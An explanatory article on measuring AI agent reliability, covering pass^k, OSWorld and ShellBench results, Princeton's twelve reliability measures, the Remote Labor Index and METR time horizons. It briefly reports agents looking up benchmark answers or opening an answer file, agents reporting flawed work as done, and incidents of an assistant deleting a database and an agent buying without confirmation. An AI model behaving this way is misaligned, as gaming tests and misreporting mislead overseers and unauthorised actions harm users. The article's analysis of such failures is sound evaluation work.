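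The error can be large. According to *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k in 2024. It succeeded on all eight attempts at 25% of the tasks, whereas the shortcut of raising 61% to the eighth power would have predicted 2%.

If an agent's success rate on a task is fixed and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding every time is that rate raised to the power of the number of attempts. An agent that gets a monthly report right 90% of the time has a 28% chance of getting all twelve right in a year.

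### 78% at least once, 36% every time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 on OSWorld's short desktop tasks ten times, using Agent S3, a scaffold that some of them had built. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly 42% of the tasks.

Even ten successes out of ten do not prove that an agent will keep succeeding. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten runs about one time in 20.

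The researchers then tested randomness, ambiguous instructions and changing plans as possible causes of the inconsistency. They ran each of 361 tasks three times, changed one thing, ran it three more times, and compared each task's results before and after the change.

They used two statistical tests. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that the agent began or stopped solving on all three attempts. If the agent gained *g* such tasks and lost *l*, the test computes (*g* − *l*)² ÷ (*g* + *l*), and a result above 3.84 counts as significant. With 30 gains and 10 losses, the result is 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 120 gains and 100 losses, the net gain is still 20, but the result is 1.8, because a difference of 20 could easily arise by chance when so many tasks change in both directions.

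McNemar's test ignores a task that improves from one success to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes such changes. It ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines.

The table gives pass^3 for the three strongest models in the study. In the last two rows, the agents also had the clarified instructions.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
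|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Desktop's appearance changed | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries after "not successful" | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries after specific feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| Plan drawn from earlier runs | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.435 |
| Plan revised once more | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.424 |

### Randomness

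A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely word. The researchers did this with three smaller open models and also removed the tiny calculation differences that arise when a server handles several requests together.

Having the models always make the most likely choice raised pass^3 from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.166 for a small Qwen model. A model run this way will also repeat a bad choice if that choice is the most likely one. All three models still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, presumably because the computer itself varied, for instance when a page took longer to load.

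Having the models write a plan once and follow it on every run didn't add much. With both the fixed plan and a temperature of zero, Qwen was back near its original score, at 0.219. OpenCUA rose slightly further, to 0.188, and UI-TARS-1.5 fell back to 0.169. These experiments did not include GPT-5, Claude or Kimi, so randomness may matter more or less for stronger models.

The researchers tested whether the stronger models could cope with a different-looking desktop. They compared three runs on the usual desktop with another set of three, in which two runs had a different cursor size, icon style, dock position and time zone, and one of those two also had new wallpaper. The number of tasks Claude solved on all three attempts fell by a net 20 in the changed set, a significant drop. GPT-5's smaller drop was not significant, and Kimi barely changed. The researchers describe the changes as cosmetic,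 but a time zone could matter in a task that involves dates. Because they changed several settings at once, it isn't clear which change caused Claude's failures.

### Instructions written with the answer key

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 0.454 to 0.576, its largest gain before any retries or feedback. Claude improved by half as much. Kimi succeeded significantly more often with them, but rarely improved enough to solve a task all three times.

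To write the clearer instructions, the researchers gave GPT-5 each task's grading script and asked it to add whatever the script checked but the instruction left out. One task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet of researchers. The new instruction named the file and its six columns, explained which paper to list, and gave the address of LeCun's Google Scholar profile. The success rate on this task rose from 0% to 100%. Some of the added information resolved real ambiguity, but the web address also let the agent skip a search that had often gone wrong.

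In another case, the fault was in the script rather than the instruction. A user asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines, but the script accepted only three. The "clarified" instruction asked for three, and the agent went from no successes to three out of three, although the failed answers would have been more useful to a real user who wanted five addresses.

The rewriting also introduced mistakes. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand, 20 because they made the task impossible and five because they made it too easy. One rewritten instruction was to darken a picture that the user wanted brighter, apparently because of a function's name in the script. Another included the web address that the agent was supposed to find. The researchers reviewed only tasks with large changes in success, so smaller hints may have remained.

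Real users have no grading script to consult, so they probably gain less from wording their requests carefully. They usually know where a file should go or whether a change should affect one document or all of them. If a request leaves out such a detail, the agent may guess differently on each run. Asking the user first would help with these details, but not with a requirement that exists only in the script.

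The same problem appears in the retry experiments, where an agent that failed could try again up to five times. In one version, the agent was told only that it had failed. In the other, a model playing the user explained what was wrong, which helped all three agents more than being told only that they had failed. For example, GPT-5 was asked to make Times New Roman the default font but changed it only for the open document. It fixed this after the simulated user explained that the change should apply to all documents.

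But the simulated user had access to the grading information too. In one task, the user wanted the setting "Dim screen when inactive" turned off. Claude turned off dimming, but the script failed it because it hadn't changed a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as idle. The simulated user then told Claude which setting to change and what value to use. A real user would probably have been happy with the first attempt.

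Retries also depend on someone noticing the failure. Because agents often report flawed work as done, a user who trusts the report may never ask for a second try.

### Changing plans

An agent can also succeed on one run and fail on the next because it chose a different approach. To test this, the researchers had a model compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at a task, then write a plan with advice on what to do and avoid. The agent followed the plan in its next three runs, and the researchers then repeated the process once.

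GPT-5 became more reliable in each round, with pass^3 rising from 0.576 to 0.618 and then to 0.651. Kimi improved in the first round and slipped slightly in the second. Claude got significantly worse, then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect Claude got worse because it often works through code, which makes changes that don't appear on the screen, so the model writing the advice missed part of what Claude had done.

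This experiment shows what practice on one task can achieve. The advice came from earlier attempts at that task and the grader's verdict on each. A company that has an agent file the same report every week could collect such advice and check the early reports by hand. Someone with a new task would have no earlier attempts to learn from.

### GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark

The gap between pass@k and pass^k on OSWorld has since become much smaller. *cua-speedrun* (September 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. The model solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Its pass^5 was 84% and its pass@5 was 88%, a gap of four percentage points, compared with 42 points for GPT-5 over ten runs.

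A task is less likely to show mixed results over five runs than over ten, and 50 tasks are a small sample. Even so, the newer agent's failures were clearly more predictable. Some of the six tasks it never solved may be among OSWorld's broken tasks.

### Everyday requests in ShellBench

The same model is much less consistent on messier work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, modelled on more than 10 million real ones. The agents use commands and software connections instead of clicks, and a typical task includes 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. The main comparison covers 12 models in five scaffolds, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each level, totalling 53,100 runs.

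On average, agents passed 44.4% of attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts (pass@3) on 61.2% of tasks and all three (pass^3) on 28.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, the three figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%. Its 26-point gap between pass@3 and pass^3 was far wider than on OSWorld.

Detailed results from Koc and colleagues cover 19 models and 84,600 attempts. These are some of them:

| Model | Average success | All three attempts |
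|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% |

The ranking changes slightly with the measure. GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower average than GPT-6.1 Sol but passes all three attempts a little more often, and the same is true of Claude Opus 5.5 and Tencent's Hy4. The averages combine all three effort levels, which affects GPT-6.2 Astra most. At its highest effort, it passed 66.4% of attempts, more than any other model in the results.

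The scaffold made little difference to the average across models, but it could greatly affect a single model's consistency. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 54.7% of tasks in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code, although its average success rate differed by only nine percentage points.

One task shows how strict the grading is. A user wants a single dinner recommendation for four people, one allergic to shellfish and another to sesame, along with the files used to decide on budget and timing. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but a recent email says it is closed for a private event. In 531 attempts, agents chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. Another 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name every source the grading criteria required.

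The criterion is fair because Zainab asked for the files, but she might not miss one left off the list. An agent that always picked the right restaurant but sometimes left out a file would have a low pass^3 here, as would one that sometimes sent her to a closed restaurant.

The grader also adds some inconsistency. A model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Random grading errors affect pass^k more than they affect the average. If a grader wrongly failed a perfect agent on one run in ten, the agent's average would be 90%, but its pass^3 would be about 73%. Part of GPT-6 Astra's 26-point gap may therefore come from the grader. OSWorld's scripts can also be wrong, but they normally give the same result the same grade every time.

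### What happens as tasks get longer

The study by Khanal and colleagues, published in spring 2026, examines longer tasks. Its 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing are divided into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

| Time a person would need | Average success |
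|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| More than 2 hours | 52.1% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, so the time a person takes is a poor guide to how many chances the agent has to make a mistake.

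Khanal and colleagues argue that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failing. They suggest that an agent that makes one mistake tends to build on it. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were like four short ones in a row, the model would be expected to succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%.

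The argument is weaker for the other models. By the same calculation, eight of the ten did better on the long tasks than predicted. The calculation is also flawed because it raises an average success rate to a power, even though the short tasks vary in difficulty. And if mistakes cluster in the same runs, more runs should finish without any mistake. If success rates fell faster than predicted, that would instead suggest that individual steps are harder in long tasks, or that agents get worse as they go on. Agents may well build on their mistakes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the AI Village, but these success rates don't show it.

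The study also found that the best models' outcomes varied more on long tasks, and it treats this as a sign of capability. Most of the increase follows from how variance depends on the success rate. A yes-or-no outcome with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which alone would more than double the variance, from 0.063 to 0.140.

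Giving agents a place to keep notes did not help with the longer tasks. It lowered the partial credit of six models and made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. But these runs lasted at most 70 steps, and the agents could still see their earlier actions. Agents in the AI Village regularly lose that record, so they need notes.

The study defines pass^k and repeats every task, but it reports only average success and partial credit by task length, so its results don't show whether agents also become less consistent as tasks get longer. *ORAgentBench* (2026) partly answers the same question for difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried each problem, a business planning task requiring mathematical optimisation, three times. It solved 18 of the 32 easy problems at least once and seven all three times. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 at least once and only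 one all three times. The agent was therefore much less consistent on the hard problems it could solve than on the easy ones.

On long projects, agents may not even finish consistently. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran many agent configurations repeatedly on four scientific tasks. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not others.

Measuring pass^10 on hours-long desktop work would be expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per task at the launch of OSWorld 2.0, so running all 108 tasks ten times at that rate would cost about $78,000. Evaluators could spend much less by repeating a random sample of the tasks, but the estimate would be less precise.

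## A reliability profile: Princeton's twelve measures

A high pass^k score means an agent keeps succeeding at a task under the same conditions. It doesn't show whether a reworded request would make the agent fail, whether the agent can tell when it is probably wrong, or how much damage it does when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose twelve measures that also cover these questions. They try to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right.

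The Princeton researchers tried the measures on 15 models with two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent finds by searching the web, reading files and running code. The researchers also used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking for a simulated customer.

### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify these terms for an agent. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Its operating conditions are not fixed, because users can ask for almost anything and the websites and software it works with keep changing.

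The researchers instead chose four concerns that recur in the safety standards of several industries. Flight software has to behave the same way every time (consistency). Aircraft sensors have to keep working in extreme temperatures and turbulence (robustness). Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each is (predictability). Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (safety). The researchers left out uptime and ease of maintenance because these depend more on a company's servers than on the agent's behaviour.

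### Consistency

To measure consistency, evaluators run each task several times. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each, with success rates of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. Its consistency scores are 1, 0.04 and 1, which average 0.68.

The third task counts as perfectly consistent, although the agent always failed it. The reason is that a user can learn not to give the agent that task. But this also means a weak agent can score well. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, the least accurate agent got only 12.9% of the questions right, yet no agent scored higher than its 0.84 for outcome consistency.

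The measure also depends on accuracy more than it appears to. An agent with an average success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy but 0.55 at 12.9%. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The result could also be partly due to smaller models failing the same tasks every time, which counts as consistency.

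The formula in the paper's first version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers pointed out the mistake, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the final version corrects it.

Two further measures compare an agent's actions across runs. One compares how often the agent used each type of action, and the other compares the order. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* restricts both to successful runs. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, searches again and answers. On its next run it searches twice, opens a page and answers. Both runs contain the same actions, so the score for action types is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four steps, so the score for order is 0.5.

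Agents generally scored lower for the order of their actions than for the types of action they took. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 got 0.71 for action types and 0.53 for order. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a weakness in planning, but the variation could be harmless, since it often doesn't matter which of two websites an agent reads first. They accept that varied approaches can be useful, and suggest dropping these two measures for creative work.

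The fourth measure covers how much cost, running time and use of other resources vary between runs. The score is e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. If *v* is 0.5, the score is 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the two action measures together, and resources.

### Robustness

Each of the three robustness measures is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its usual accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

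For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrites each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For environment robustness, the test software changes formats without changing the content. The flight database might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or rename "flight_number" as "flightNumber". For fault robustness, the software interferes with 20% of the agent's tool calls, for instance by simulating a timeout or a server error.

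Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults and changed formats, but the fault test may be too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of faults would remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a website that is down for hours.

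Agents had more trouble with reworded prompts. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* results for Google, it rose from 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors in GPT-4o's rewrites, because a rewrite that changed a detail would make the agent look fragile. The filter the researchers describe removes only formatting debris and very short rewrites, so it could miss such changes.

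### Predictability

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had told a customer, wrongly and with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. An agent that warned users when it was likely to be wrong would be much easier to supervise.

To test for this, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. To calculate it, the researchers pair every success with every failure and take the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, counting ties as half.

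Suppose two agents each get seven tasks out of ten right. Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 95% on its seven successes and 85% on its three failures.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier measure | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Agent A's reports show how often it fails but not on which tasks. Agent B is overconfident, but its user could find every mistake by checking the three tasks where its confidence was lower.

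The Brier measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as the predictability score because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. But in this example, the two agents get nearly the same score even though a user should treat their reports very differently.

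Calibration has generally improved more than discrimination. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance. OpenAI's models improved on both measures on the airline tasks. Calibration rose from 0.73 in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.89 in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72.

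The Brier measure also rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate. On the airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 with an accuracy of 59.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 with an accuracy of 80.8%. Both scores are only about 0.01 higher than an equally accurate agent would get by always reporting 100% confidence, so the apparent gain in predictability is hardly more than the gain in accuracy.

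A review of the paper's first version, posted on the preprint-review site PREreview, objects that the question's wording can sway an agent's stated confidence. The researchers chose to ask agents for their confidence because ordinary users of the leading models can't see the internal probabilities that some alternatives require, and because a separate judge would add cost and delay.

### Safety

For the two safety measures, GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. On the airline tasks, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, change bookings only with permission, and resist pressure to bend the airline's policies. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. Harm severity covers only the runs with a violation. The worst violation in each run gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is 1 minus the average weight,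 so a higher score means less harm.

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, and these violations had an average weight of 0.6. Its combined safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average can hide a rare disaster. If safety were included, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could offset the catastrophes in its overall score with consistent resource use. The researchers want users to treat safety as a separate, strict requirement. But the safety score is also an average, and this agent would get 0.99. Reporting the number and kind of serious violations would be more informative.

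The weights are lenient as well. The judge's instructions class a violation rated 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula counts the same rating as medium severity and gives it half the weight.

The researchers argue that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents, including Replit's assistant deleting a database and OpenAI's Operator agent making a purchase without its user's confirmation. They did not run the tests on those agents, so they are judging in hindsight.

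### How newer models compare with older ones

Six of the 15 models are from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. All 15 came out between March 2024 and May 2026. Their accuracy, averaged over both benchmarks, ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability, the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

The table compares three older models with newer ones from the same company.

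| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.80 | 0.87 → 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.95 |
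| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.92 → 0.97 |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 clearly beats GPT-5.2 in the table, so the comparison may be with another version of GPT-5.2 in the study, one that spends more effort on reasoning.

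Newer models mostly broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 14% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

Some of these differences are tiny. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published airline scores fit three runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3), and no number of successes in 130 runs (26 × 5) gives that percentage. Its outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 corresponds to six, so the improvement amounts to one task. The sample is also too small to rule out rare violations, since an agent that broke no rules in 78 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of almost 4%.

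### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the remaining 26. On this smaller set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 71.8% instead of 52.8%, and its calibration is 0.77 instead of 0.56. Calibration improves because an agent that is rightly confident in good work looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Robustness did not improve in the same way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

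On GAIA, some agents looked up the answers online, a behavior also seen in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's earlier log inspections. Agents could also open a file containing the correct answer. The researchers blocked access to both sources before the final version.

They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The outcome formula would have given an agent that failed those tasks on every run a perfect consistency score on them. Evaluators should therefore check whether an agent had a fair chance to succeed before interpreting a high consistency score.

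### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. They found moderate progress in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, perhaps because an agent has fewer ways to go wrong in an airline's booking system than on the open web.

The rates of improvement in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare directly. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but 12 of the 15 agents average more than 0.9 for robustness, so that third of the reliability score has little room to rise. An alternative is to compare how much of the remaining shortfall from 1 each newer model removed. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash removed 53% of its predecessor's errors and 50% of its shortfall in reliability. On GAIA, it removed 61% of the errors but only 38% of the shortfall in reliability. The other two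 pairs in the table also show a much wider gap on GAIA than on the airline tasks. The lag in reliability is therefore well supported for GAIA, but on the airline tasks it depends largely on the choice of scale.

Equal weighting also affects the result. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was hardly more consistent than GPT-5.2 but much more robust, mainly because its score for handling faults rose from 0.62 to 1.00. That might be a big improvement for a user with an unreliable network, but it would make almost no difference to one who needs the same result every time. The PREreview reviewer, who strongly recommended accepting the paper, said it gives no guidance on choosing weights for a particular use. The final paper keeps equal weights as a default and advises users to look at the individual measures that matter to them.

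That advice is sound, because the overall score can make two agents look equally dependable when one is correct far more often. One agent answered 25.7% of GAIA's questions correctly but scored 0.82 for reliability, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2% correctly.

The reviewer also suspects that some of the measures overlap and asks for an analysis of their correlations. The published averages suggest that reliability and accuracy overlap considerably, since the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. In the final paper, Rabanser and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but argue that two agents with the same lower accuracy can fail in very different ways.

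Their results support this better for weaker agents than for stronger ones. Three agents with accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8% have reliability scores from 0.73 to 0.80. Three others, with accuracies of 79% to 80%, score between 0.84 and 0.86.

The conclusion may also not carry over to computer use, because neither benchmark involves a full desktop. The airline agents call ready-made functions, and the GAIA agents use browsing and code tools, so neither group has to find buttons on a screen or use notes to continue a long task. The researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark and plan to add Claude Code and Codex. The reviewer would also like tests in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where mistakes are more serious.

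In late November 2026 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest from May. Results for a later model suggest that consistency can catch up on short desktop tasks. The Princeton formula gives GPT-6 Astra an outcome consistency of 0.97 across repeated runs on OSWorld, compared with an average of 0.87 for the best agent in the study. Astra was much less consistent on ShellBench's messier everyday requests.

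## From test results to judgments about autonomous work

An employer can't easily tell from GPT-6 Astra's score on short desktop tasks which jobs it could do unsupervised. Two widely cited measures express results in more familiar terms. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an agent completes to a professional's standard. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

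### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws on 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

The agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They judge the work as a whole because early trials showed that a design could meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

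In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. The evaluators found 45.6% of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image-making, report writing and code for interactive charts.

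The best score rose more than sixteenfold in the 13 months to November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even at 41.3%, the agent's work fell short on most projects.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half its automation rate. If newer agents also do better on cheaper projects, an automation rate of 41.3% will represent less than 41.3% of the projects' total dollar value.

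The evaluators' judgments may also have become less dependable. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but high agreement is likely when nearly every submission fails. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of submissions would agree about 95% of the time. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, which is enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a wrong measurement in a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

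### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They asked freelancers for any missing details, so that each brief would contain everything the agent needed.

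Real clients forget details, change their minds and reply to drafts. An agent that never asks questions loses nothing on the index, but it might produce the wrong thing for a real client. On the other hand, a client might ask for one correction and then accept a draft that the evaluators rejected. The index also has no shared workspace where a colleague could overwrite a file or pass on a false claim, so a high score is no evidence that an agent would avoid the mistakes agents made in the AI Village.

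Mazeika and colleagues calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if each goes to whichever person or agent can do it acceptably at the lowest price. This calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the cost of checking the work to find out which attempts failed.

Suppose a logo costs $200 from a freelancer and $10 to attempt with an agent, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the agent's work isn't good enough. Trying the agent first saves money on average only if the success rate times $200 is more than $10 plus the cost of checking. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client avoids an average of $5 in freelancer fees, which is less than the cost of the attempt. At 41.3%, the client avoids $82.60, so trying the agent saves money if checking costs less than $72.60. That makes sense for a client who can judge a logo at a glance, but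 it may not save anything when an engineer has to check a mechanical drawing.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits this curve to the results:

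*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the formula gives 80%, is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method. GPT-5's is 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also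 warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced employee might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six runs would give the same result on only about 3% of them (2 ÷ 2⁶). A user who learns which tasks belong to the first third can rely on the agent for those tasks more than its horizon implies.

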